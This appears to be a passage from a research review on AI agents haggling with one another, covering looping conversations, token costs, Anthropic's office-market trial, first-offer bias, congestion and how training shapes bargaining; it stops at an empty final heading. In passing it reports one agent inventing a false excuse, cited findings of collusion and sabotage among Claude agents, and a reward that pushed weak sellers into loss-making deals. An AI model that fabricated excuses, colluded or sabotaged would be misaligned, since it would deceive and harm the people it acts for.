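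When Anthropic gave copies of Opus 4 a way to end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they left before the emoji and the silence, so much of the endless talk came from the loop that kept them replying. Agents with an exit can still be slow to finish. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents had one, but the buyer's agent that welcomed its guest to the hotel then asked whether it could help with anything else. Echoing can lengthen a conversation this way because customer-service language often invites a reply.

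Agents can also have trouble judging when a conversation is over. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) reports that pairs of agents simulating counselling sessions often missed natural stopping points, even though they could see the whole conversation. In *Allen* (2025), a system for coordinating agents, the agents mark whether each message needs a reply. This allows a conversation to end with a thank-you, but it continues as long as both agents keep asking for replies.

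Luo and Laban had a separate model, rather than the two speakers, decide when to end the conversation. It checked the latest turns and ended the conversation if the client had said thanks or goodbye. They also limited each agent to 25 turns. Bargaining would need a more careful rule, since a buyer's agent might write, "Thank you, but could you do $80?"

Until two agents agree on a price, each offer gives the next message a purpose. After that they have nothing left to settle, much like two copies of a model with no task. Evidence from idle agents therefore applies best to the messages sent after a deal, and less well to the bargaining itself, where an agent that repeats an offer may be holding firm for a good reason.

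None of these studies measured a runaway haggle between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues' sales conversations come closest, but those with echoing were less than one turn longer on average than the rest (9.6 against 8.7), and the limit of 12 turns per agent would have cut off anything much longer. AgenticPay also limited its haggles. Copies of one small model ran out of rounds almost half the time, and it is unknown how long they would have continued.

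### What a long haggle would cost

Suppose each message has 200 tokens, and each agent rereads the whole transcript before replying. The first message requires no rereading, the second requires reading one message, the third two, and so on. A conversation of *N* messages therefore requires reading

200 × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens. The table adds a cost, assuming for illustration that a model charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. It leaves out the agents' instructions and any private reasoning.

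| Messages | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,000 | 6,000 | $0.35 |
| 100 | 990,000 | 20,000 | $3.27 |
| 300 | 8,970,000 | 60,000 | $27.81 |

If the agents were haggling over the chair, 300 messages would use up nearly all of the $30 surplus. But even the 300th message would cost only about 18 cents, so an agent that compared this with the few dollars still in dispute could easily decide to send one more.

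The number of messages matters more than how much time passes. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens, as many as a haggle of only 25 messages would need for reading alone. Two agents that reply within seconds could send 300 messages in well under an hour.

Caching reduces the cost because the provider stores the part of the transcript that a model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. If rereading cost a tenth of the normal price, the 300-message haggle would cost about $4. Private reasoning could raise the total again, even if the program never added the reasoning to the transcript. At 2,500 tokens per message, roughly what Sehgal and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, it would add 750,000 written tokens, or about $11.

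## Agents trading in real marketplaces

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The owners then met and handed everything over. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that mostly worked, with only one conversation that dragged on.

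### The week's trading

Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Participants couldn't step in or approve deals once trading began. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

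The market ran four times in parallel. In the run that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, so both sides of every negotiation used the same model. A second run had the same set-up. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned which run counted only after they had completed a survey about all four.

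The real run's 186 deals covered roughly a third of the items on offer. That share isn't comparable with the deal rates in the experiments, because an unsold item may have attracted no buyer. The other three runs averaged 199 deals, so agents evidently still made deals in a market that included weaker ones.

These results fit the more encouraging laboratory findings, since Opus 4.5 also always reached a deal with copies of itself in AgenticPay. This market did not include the small models that had the worst deadlocks in AgenticPay and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

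### A bike for $65

One participant, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted that it wanted any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. An agent for Rowan's colleague Celine offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tires and the latch and suggested that they "meet in the middle at $55". Celine's agent proposed to "split the difference" at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

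The haggling took five messages, including the advertisement. Each side moved $10, and neither repeated itself. The $55 offer was an ordinary low bid in friendly language. It would have been a midpoint only if Rowan's agent had bid $35 first. The $65 price is exactly halfway between the two offers.

We would need both owners' limits to tell whether this was the harmful kind of midpoint settlement, and Anthropic doesn't give Celine's minimum. Rowan's limit was probably below $100, since that was each participant's budget for the whole market and probably more than an old bike was worth to him. If his limit was $100, then $65 was the middle of the bargaining range only if Celine would have taken $30.

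Announcing the $100 budget hurt this buyer less than announcing a budget hurt some of the car buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Celine's agent asked for $75 even though it could see the budget. Perhaps Celine had set that price in her interview.

In another run, Celine's agent used Haiku and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The owners' instructions hadn't changed, so the $27 difference came from the agents or from chance. Anthropic picked this case as an illustration, and the average gap between the models was much smaller.

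### How the turn loop limited the talk

Anthropic let the agents make and answer offers in ordinary language instead of following a fixed negotiation protocol, but its software controlled when each agent could act. The software looped through the agents at random, and on its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

In the basic turn loop, every message triggers a reply, but in the office market an agent could not reply until its next turn, and by then it might have had something more useful to do.

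If the program drew one of the 69 agents at random for each turn, a given agent would wait 69 turns on average, and the four replies in the bike haggle would take about 276 turns. Meanwhile, any of the other 67 agents could offer Rowan a better bike or Celine a better price. Waiting therefore carried a risk of losing the deal, much like the risk that Rasmusen uses in place of impatience. The loop also capped the number of messages at the number of turns the program ran.

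We can explain why two agents couldn't flood this market with messages. But Anthropic didn't compare the loop with other ways of taking turns, and its article gives no message counts, so we don't know how many messages the loop prevented.

One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and although there was no price to negotiate, it had what Anthropic calls a "surprisingly protracted" discussion with an interested colleague's agent. At one point an agent apologized for its slow reply and made up an excuse, saying it had been busy moving into a new home and had acquired an interesting chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

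Two agents bargaining over a price can see the gap between their offers narrow, and they are done when it closes. The two agents arranging a free day out with a dog had no such sign that they were done, though they did eventually agree, and the colleague got to spend the day with the dog. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the Anthropic agents that chatted through the night, had a channel to themselves and no deal to negotiate.

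### What a weaker agent cost its owner

Forty-four items sold in both of the mixed runs, once through an Opus seller and once through a Haiku seller. The Opus sellers got $3.64 more per item on average. A broader estimate, which compares sales of the same item across all four runs, is that sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

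A seller's agent can lose money without agreeing to anything absurd. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, several buyers competed for it, and the price rose to $65. Zhu and colleagues' car buyers had no rivals, but here a buyer who refused to go above $60 would have lost the ruby to someone else.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that buyers lost by using Haiku on the same item. Much of the gap probably arose because the two groups bought different items. Even the same-item estimates aren't fully controlled, because the agents chose their own trading partners.

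The owners barely noticed this. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If each person had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

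Ratings near the middle are therefore weak evidence that the prices were good. If owners can't detect a disadvantage that is clear from the prices, their satisfaction doesn't show that their deals were fair. An average of 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, as the average price did in Deng and colleagues' haggles. The ratings do suggest that few people felt cheated, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

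### Whether instructions mattered

Some owners asked for a gentle agent. One wrote that the buyers and sellers were his coworkers, so he wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". A different owner instead told his agent to negotiate hard and open with a very low offer.

Neither approach had a clear effect on the results. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than the others, which is well within the range of chance.

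That doesn't prove instructions are useless. Judging by the p-value Anthropic reports, the margin of error for aggressive buyers runs from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. A study of this size might therefore have missed a saving from hard bargaining as large as the one from using Opus. The agents did follow some instructions, as the cowboy example shows.

In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. These repeated runs are better evidence than the bike or ruby examples because they make it much easier to separate a real effect from luck.

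### Good trading on poor information

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice suited his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned and no way to check with him.

Anthropic used the book swap to measure how well agents knew their owners' preferences. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. Ten books make 45 possible pairs, and agents preferred the same book as their owners in 61% of them, or about 27 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

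Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But when an agent trades one book for another that it thinks its owner would prefer, it will still be wrong about 40% of the time for a typical pair of books. Even perfect bargaining can't correct this, because the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. By that account, none of the four failures was the main problem here. Laboratory price negotiations can't reveal missing information about the owner, because the experimenter writes the owner's limit into the prompt and it is correct by definition. A real owner may never have settled on a limit, or may mention only some of what matters in a five-minute chat.

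### Why this was an easy market

Both markets were friendly. Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked together at Anthropic, which makes the model. They spent money they had been given, and the average price was only about $20. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that companies might design their offers to exploit other people's agents or trick those agents into revealing secrets.

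All the agents in Project Deal were also versions of Claude. Opus against Haiku is cross-play, but both models come from one developer. An all-Claude market could not have exposed a weakness that only some other model brings out, as o3 brought one out in GPT-4.1 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often agents broke their owners' limits.

Anthropic's later *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Anthropic argues that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are in that position, though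 haggling over a used bike is too brief to test the relationship much. Anthropic also warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might add up to bad results for a whole system.

### Taking the first offer

One such quirk is a habit of accepting whichever offer arrives first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) found it in a simulated market, where they could control how many sellers a buyer met and how quickly each one replied. They invented all the customers and businesses and gave each an agent. The customers wanted things like a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking, or a building contractor.

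An agent in this market can search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. At first, the customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget. The agents find out by messaging each other. Bansal and colleagues see this as the main attraction of such markets, because a business rarely lists every possible order on its website, and a person would have to telephone to ask.

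The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when search conditions were ideal. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model was heavily biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one.

A buyer's agent that takes the first acceptable offer resembles the agents that settled early in Zhu and colleagues' car negotiations. When there are several sellers, this habit also affects how they compete. Suppose three sellers have the same office chair, and the buyer can pay up to $90. The first replies within a second and asks $85, the second takes five seconds and asks $70, and the third takes twenty seconds and asks $65. The agent pays $85, though waiting for the third seller would have saved $20. Sellers learn to compete more on speed than on price.

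A person might sensibly take the first decent offer to save effort, but an agent can take nineteen seconds longer with almost no downside for its owner, unless someone else is about to buy the chair.

### When asking costs almost nothing

The opposite habit, asking everyone, creates a different problem. Suppose many sellers offer the same chair at firm prices spread evenly between $60 and $90. A buyer who asks *n* of them can expect the lowest price to be

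60 + 30/(*n* + 1)

dollars. That is $75 with one seller, $70 with two and $66 with four. Asking the *n*th seller saves an average of 30/(*n*(*n* + 1)) dollars, so each extra enquiry is worth less than the one before. It makes sense to continue for as long as the saving covers the cost of asking.

If each enquiry costs $1.50, about what haggling cost the phone buyers on Taobao, the buyer should stop after four sellers. If it costs one cent, the buyer should ask 54, so in a market with fifty sellers every buyer's agent would contact all of them.

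When many buyers contact every seller, the cost of messages can use up most of the surplus from a sale. Suppose 1,000 buyers each contact all fifty sellers, and each seller has one chair. That makes 50,000 conversations for at most fifty sales. A five-message conversation costs about two cents in total, at the prices assumed earlier for a long haggle. With 1,000 conversations for every chair sold, the conversations cost $21 per sale. If a sale creates $30 of surplus, only $9 remains.

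This is runaway message volume even though no pair of agents has exchanged more than five messages, so a limit on turns would not help. Buyers would have no reason to send fewer messages, because each pays only for its own side of its conversations, while each seller has to read and answer 1,000 enquiries. Sellers might ignore most of them and could then miss the buyer who would have paid the most.

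Economists call this congestion. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list it among the frictions that agents may bring to markets, along with price obfuscation, where sellers make their real prices hard to compare. The title refers to Ronald Coase, an economist who studied the costs of doing business through markets. Agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and drawing up contracts, and Shahidi and colleagues expect real gains from that. But easier communication also makes it worthwhile to contact everyone. They treat whether people will end up better off overall as an open empirical question. They also argue that agents make new kinds of market design possible, partly because agents make it easier to find out what people want and verify who they are.

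The office market in Project Deal largely avoided the problem. Its 69 agents formed 2,346 possible pairs, but when Rowan's agent wanted a bike, it posted one advertisement in a shared channel instead of asking the other 68 agents one by one, and Celine's agent answered. This works with 69 agents, but in a market of a million, no agent could read every advertisement, so a search tool would have to select which ones each agent saw.

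An agent can also both ask every seller and take the first offer, which is worse than doing either alone. If fast sellers are no cheaper than slow ones, a buyer's agent that contacts fifty sellers and accepts the first reply pays $75 on average. It would pay the same average price if it asked only one seller, and the other forty-nine wouldn't have to answer.

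## Which failures come from shared training

A buyer's agent that accepts the first reply it gets might do so for at least three reasons. Its developers may have trained it to please whoever writes to it. It may be too weak to keep track of how much it could save. Or its prompt and software may reward a quick deal, so that any agent in its place would do the same.

If post-training makes models agreeable, and most developers post-train in similar ways, then both agents in a negotiation should lean towards agreement, whatever their size. A model should bargain harder before post-training than after it, and people should bargain harder than models. Deadlock should be rare, because both agents would be inclined to give way.

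Failures caused by weak models should become less common as models improve, and one strong agent may be enough to prevent them. Failures caused by the game should appear or disappear when the prompt, the turn limit or the reward changes, even if the models stay the same. A failure can have more than one cause, so the most useful studies change one factor at a time.

### Before and after post-training

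The most direct test would have a model haggle before and after its post-training. The nearest experiment had models predict the decisions people made when they haggled. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models with downloadable weights. (This is a different group from the researchers who got Ash and Flux to talk for nine days.) Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained model from the same developer.

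Shapira and colleagues had pairs of models, one base and one post-trained, read a negotiation up to the point where a person had to accept or refuse, then compared the probability each model gave to "accept" with what the person did. In a game where two players take turns proposing how to divide a shrinking sum, the base model predicted people's choices better in 75 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. In price negotiations, the base model did better in 25 pairs and the post-trained model in 1. Base models also did better in most comparisons when both models read the same plain text, and when both read the chat format that only post-trained models are trained on.

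In the first round of the division game, the post-trained models predicted people's choices better than the base models, by 61 pairs to 32. From the second round on, the base models did better, by 82 pairs to 4. Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of, which is a fair guide to what people do before the players have any history with each other. Later, people retaliate and bluff, and the post-trained models are worse at anticipating this.

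They link this to a known result about training on ratings. If a model originally gives a reply *x* the probability π₀(*x*), and raters give that reply a score *r*(*x*), the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the chair's seller has just named a firm $85, and a base model playing the buyer would accept 40% of the time, make a counteroffer 40% of the time and refuse 20% of the time. If raters score those replies 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 0.5, the trained model accepts 70% of the time, counters 26% and refuses 5%. The scores are invented, and nobody knows whether real raters, who mostly judge ordinary chat, would prefer acceptance in a haggle. But the example shows how a mild preference can make refusals rare.

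The prediction results don't establish that this happened. Shapira and colleagues measured correlation, which ignores constant errors. A model that always overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points would score as well as one whose estimates were correct. So the post-trained models could have predicted too many acceptances, too few, or the right number but in the wrong cases. The models were also predicting people's choices, which is a different task from making their own.

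The study shows that post-training changes how a model interprets bargaining, especially in the later rounds, where deadlocks and spirals develop. Prompts did little to reverse this. When the prompt gave the models a selfish persona, the base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons.

It would be hard to use free-text bargaining to compare models directly before and after post-training. When Shapira and colleagues simplified the answer format, the base models' probability of giving a valid decision fell from about 90% to below 10%. The experiment would need a fixed set of actions, similar to the tool calls that Bergemann and colleagues use.

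### Training a model to haggle

Bergemann and colleagues varied the training. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 haggling with itself. They then learned by reinforcement while haggling with GPT-4.1. The program ran each scenario eight times and made the models more likely to repeat the choices from the better-scoring attempts.

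Imitation training made the models tougher bargainers. Against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer and from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller. But the 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The 14-billion-parameter seller closed 99.0% of possible deals, and its share of the surplus ended at 40.2%, close to its original 39.4%.

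The 8-billion-parameter buyer was an exception, because imitation raised its deal rate too, from 53.5% to 69.8%. It had been the weakest bargainer, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest that imitation mainly taught it to haggle coherently.

They blame the reversal on the reward. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for valid tool calls and consistent behaviour, and up to 1 more for its share of the surplus. It earned no surplus points if it walked away or agreed to a loss. Suppose the chair's seller, with a minimum of $60, meets a buyer who can pay only $50. The seller should refuse, but selling at $50 scores the same. The consistency check would not catch the mistake either, because it only penalizes things like accepting an offer worse than one the model has already rejected.

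Closing a deal could therefore raise the score but never lower it. When no good deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller agreed to a loss 4% of the time before training, at most 0.5% after imitation, and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14-billion-parameter seller had the same reward and never went above 0.25%, so the flawed reward seems to lead to losing deals only when the model is weak.

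Multiplying deal rate by surplus share shows how far the reward explains the reversal. After reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter seller closed 99.0% of possible deals against GPT-4.1 and took an average of 40.2% of the surplus in each, or about 40% per possible deal. To match that while closing only 49.3% of deals, it would have needed about 81% of the surplus each time, far more than the imitation-trained sellers were getting. By this measure, closing more deals for a smaller share of the surplus was an improvement.

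The same calculation doesn't work for the 8-billion-parameter buyer. After imitation it averaged 0.698 × 0.408, or 0.28. After reinforcement learning its share was 20.4%, so it would have averaged only 0.20 even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning lowered the part of the score that measured bargaining. Perhaps the points for valid tool calls and consistency steered training away from bargaining, or the run went badly. Bergemann and colleagues call their experiment a pilot.

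A reward can also favour agreement without making a seller concede easily. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. A deal scored between 0, for the seller's worst possible contract, and 1, for its best. Failing to agree scored −0.3, so even the worst contract was better for the seller than no deal.

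Before training, the sellers already reached a deal in 94% to 100% of their negotiations with two strong buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, so they could raise their scores mainly by getting better terms. Training raised the 31-billion-parameter seller's average score from 0.542 to 0.620, and it still closed every deal. About 93% of its gain on those deals came at the buyer's expense. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, imitation had left the 14-billion-parameter seller losing half its deals, so agreeing more often was the easiest way to improve.

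Tabacof and Joglekar also produced a deadlock by overtraining one copy of the 2.3-billion-parameter seller, using updates ten times the usual size. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%. In its failed negotiations, it repeated the same refusal to concede on all twelve of its turns, although each failure lowered its score by 0.3 points. The stubbornness helped against GPT-5.6-Terra, where the seller's average score rose by 0.112, but the seller showed no gain against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners had all been GPT models, so it had apparently learned a routine that worked on them. Training did cause this repetition loop, but by making the seller less agreeable.

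### Copies and strangers

If two copies of a model fail because they share habits, a different partner should change the result. Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from three companies with one another in 1,440 supply-contract negotiations, and every one ended in a deal. Each model had also always reached a deal with a copy of itself, so changing the partner did not affect whether they agreed.

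It greatly affected how they divided the surplus. The table gives the buyer's average share for each pairing, with copies of the same model on the diagonal.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

When Qwen bargains with itself, the buyer gets 91.4%, which the other pairings nearly predict. With a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing the GPT-5.2 buyer with Qwen adds 21.2 points to the buyer's share. With a GPT-5.2 buyer, replacing the GPT-5.2 seller with Qwen adds 28.5 points. Adding both to the 37.9% the buyer gets when GPT-5.2 plays both sides gives 87.6%. Qwen is a strong buyer and a weak seller, and both tendencies raise the buyer's share when it bargains with itself. The same sum for Gemini gives 59.4% instead of the actual 53.9%,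 so the fit is rough, but nothing suggests that copies of a model bargain differently with each other because they are copies.

Liang and Xu cite such differences to argue that one shared bias from post-training can't explain the splits. If training on human ratings made every model favour buyers, all three companies' models should lean the same way, and they don't. This is a good argument against a shared bias towards buyers, but a weaker one against a shared tendency to agree, because two agents that both tend to agree can still divide the surplus unevenly if one asks for more.

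In the same negotiations, the models also shared a tendency towards an even split. When the prompts described a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the buyer should in theory have got 91.4% of the surplus, but buyers in the mixed pairings got 80.6%. With the patience reversed, the buyer should have got 13.1%, but buyers got 46.1%. All nine models had shown the same tendency when bargaining with copies of themselves.

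Either a shared preference for fairness or an inability to work out the value of patience would produce this pull. A preference for fairness need not come from post-training. People split the difference in every market that Keniston and colleagues examined, and models are trained on a great deal of human writing before anyone rates their replies.

Loss-making deals depended much more on ability. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, these deals came mostly from two older models that don't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, was also among the three weakest models but made such deals only 2.9% of the time, so reasoning may also matter. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell steadily as the models got larger. This is stronger evidence for ability because models in one family have more similar training.

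### Different habits, same round numbers

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found more differences between models in a simpler bargaining game. The seller's limit was always 40 and the buyer's 60, in an invented currency. Each of six models played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

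In a second experiment with copies of Claude and Gemini, the seller's limit varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80. Both models' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the seller's cost, although a careful seller would open higher when its costs were higher. The models may have picked up this preference for round numbers, which people share, from ordinary text.

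A seller that always says 50 can seem fair if we look only at average prices, because the average midpoint of the two limits in this experiment was also 50. Averages similarly hid the lopsided deals in Deng and colleagues' haggles. In a single haggle with limits of 40 and 80, the midpoint would be 60, not 50.

Ríos and colleagues also report that the opening price strongly predicted the final price, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because they rescaled both prices as positions between the two limits before comparing them. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45. With limits of 20 and 60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.625. With limits of 40 and 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The rescaled prices move together when the limits change, even though the actual prices stay the same.

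The basic finding probably holds despite this problem. The final prices were close to the opening prices, so buyers evidently didn't push sellers down far. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did no such rescaling and also found that the first price in a car sale strongly predicted the last one. How much each side cared about price was only a weak predictor.

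### Agents that know what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues, from the same Salesforce group that measured echoing, tested whether agents bargain badly because they misread the other side. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents got a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a long warranty should be able to offer one in return for a higher price.

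Sellers with the list did worse. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible contract, their average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyers' rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 negotiations per condition, the sellers' drop alone could be due to chance. But if those averages cover only completed deals, counting failures as zero lowers the sellers' result from 0.39 without the list to 0.31 with it, while the buyers' stays at about 0.56. In that case, the list would have hurt the sellers without helping the buyers.

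Cosentino and colleagues had a model read the agents' private reasoning and found that the agents had understood the list. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers were right about the seller's priorities more than 70% of the time. But the agents used this knowledge poorly. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from cases where the buyer had conceded instead.

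Buyers, by contrast, moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. Both agents were copies of the same model, so general agreeableness doesn't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the model has a narrower habit of treating buyers the way a salesperson treats customers. The same habit may explain why some buyers' agents began to talk like hotel staff. The experiment can't show whether the model learned this habit in post-training or from the many sales conversations in ordinary text.

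The habit also doesn't determine the outcome of every negotiation. Sellers took most of the surplus in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where they posted the first price and had instructions to open ambitiously.

Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents plan each trade by stating, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and did not make the contracts more efficient. Each plan made sense by itself, but the two agents' plans often interfered with each other. The agents seem to have a limited ability to plan several turns ahead. A fixed template can't remove that limit, but a stronger model might not have it.

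### People, and the idea that any deal beats none

If post-training makes agents agreeable, they should refuse fewer offers than people do. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. They then gave the same starting chips to groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, both 2024 models. The players in each group valued the colours differently and took turns proposing swaps.

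In the medium version of the game, people captured 59% of the possible gains and language models as much as 62%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o. The models proposed swaps that gave the others a good deal, and other models usually accepted, while people proposed swaps that looked fairer but that other people rejected more often. A program that tracked what the others' chips might be worth to them did best, capturing up to 80% of the possible gains, even though it made greedy proposals that often failed. So an agent can frequently refuse offers, or have its own refused, and still bargain well.

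Shared agreeableness would produce this pattern, but no group mixed people with models, so we can't tell whether the models' offers succeeded because they were generous or because the agents judging them were lenient. People and models also differ in many ways besides post-training. A three-player chip game that ends after nine proposals leaves little room for deadlock.

Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026) for the finding that language-model agents are more inclined to agree than people are, which raises efficiency but may also raise inequality. This finding is the basis for a stronger claim, that models treat any agreement as better than none, but it doesn't establish that claim, because an agent that agrees more readily than a person can still refuse a bad deal.

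Most current models refuse bad deals. Zhang and colleagues' models made only one deal in 7,800 negotiations where no good deal was possible. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers never refuse, but only because their reward scored no deal below the worst contract. An agent trained that way would keep accepting bad deals in markets where walking away is sometimes right.

### How much the instructions matter

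In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments between agents running on the same model, the agents' instructions affected how they split the surplus more than anything else the experimenters varied. Training had therefore not fixed how the agents bargained. The varied factors together explained about 15% of the variation in the split, and the patience figures in the prompt accounted for nine tenths of that. The calculation leaves out which company made the model, and most of the variation remains unexplained. When the prompts made the buyer the patient side instead of the seller, the buyer's average share rose by about 30 percentage points, which would not have happened if the agents always met in the middle.

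Larger tests have varied who writes the instructions. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held 182,812 negotiations. The prompts' strategies were a main influence on the results, and a warm style had a large influence in open-ended talk. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025), in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Project Deal found no clear effect of instructions, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

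The friendly tone of the messages probably matters less for reaching a deal than it seems to. When Liang and Xu removed the chat and let agents exchange only numbers, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, so the agents' tendency to agree works mostly through the offers they choose.

### Where each failure comes from

**Deadlock** comes mainly from weak models in games that give them no good way to stop. Shared agreeableness should make deadlock less likely, and the strongest models almost always reach a deal when one is possible, whether they face a copy of themselves or a different model. In AgenticPay, failures nearly vanished when a weak model negotiated with a strong one. The over-trained Gemma seller shows that training can produce deadlock, but that seller was trained to be tough. Confidence is high for short negotiations over price and lower for long negotiations with many terms,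 which few researchers have tested.

**Midpoint settlement** is the most likely of the four failures to have a shared source. Models from three companies all move the split towards half, and early evidence suggests that they also share a tendency to choose round numbers. But the source could be human writing instead of post-training, and stated patience changes the split too much for the models to be following a fixed rule. We have moderate confidence that the tendency towards half is shared, but low confidence that post-training causes it, because none of these studies tested how a model bargains both before and after post-training.

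**Concession spirals** depend more on a weak seller than on two agreeable agents. Loss-making deals are concentrated in older and smaller models, and GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in the tournament only when o3 was buying. Training contributes through rewards that never penalize a bad deal, and models seem to habitually accommodate buyers when selling. Confidence is moderate because most of the studies count bad deals at the end of a negotiation and don't trace the concessions that led to them.

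**Runaway message volume** comes mostly from the software loop that keeps prompting agents for replies. The loop is almost certainly necessary, since no agent can send endless messages unless the software keeps giving it turns. Agents that can leave do so, and agents with a deal to reach usually finish in a few rounds. Training seems to affect what agents say if the loop continues, since older Claude models turned to spiritual talk and newer ones send single emoji. Training can also shorten a haggle. After training with larger updates, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma seller averaged 7.3 turns per haggle instead of 10.3. How much post-training adds to runaway volume is unknown, because none of these studies has measured a runaway haggle over a price.

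## Rules that bound a haggle

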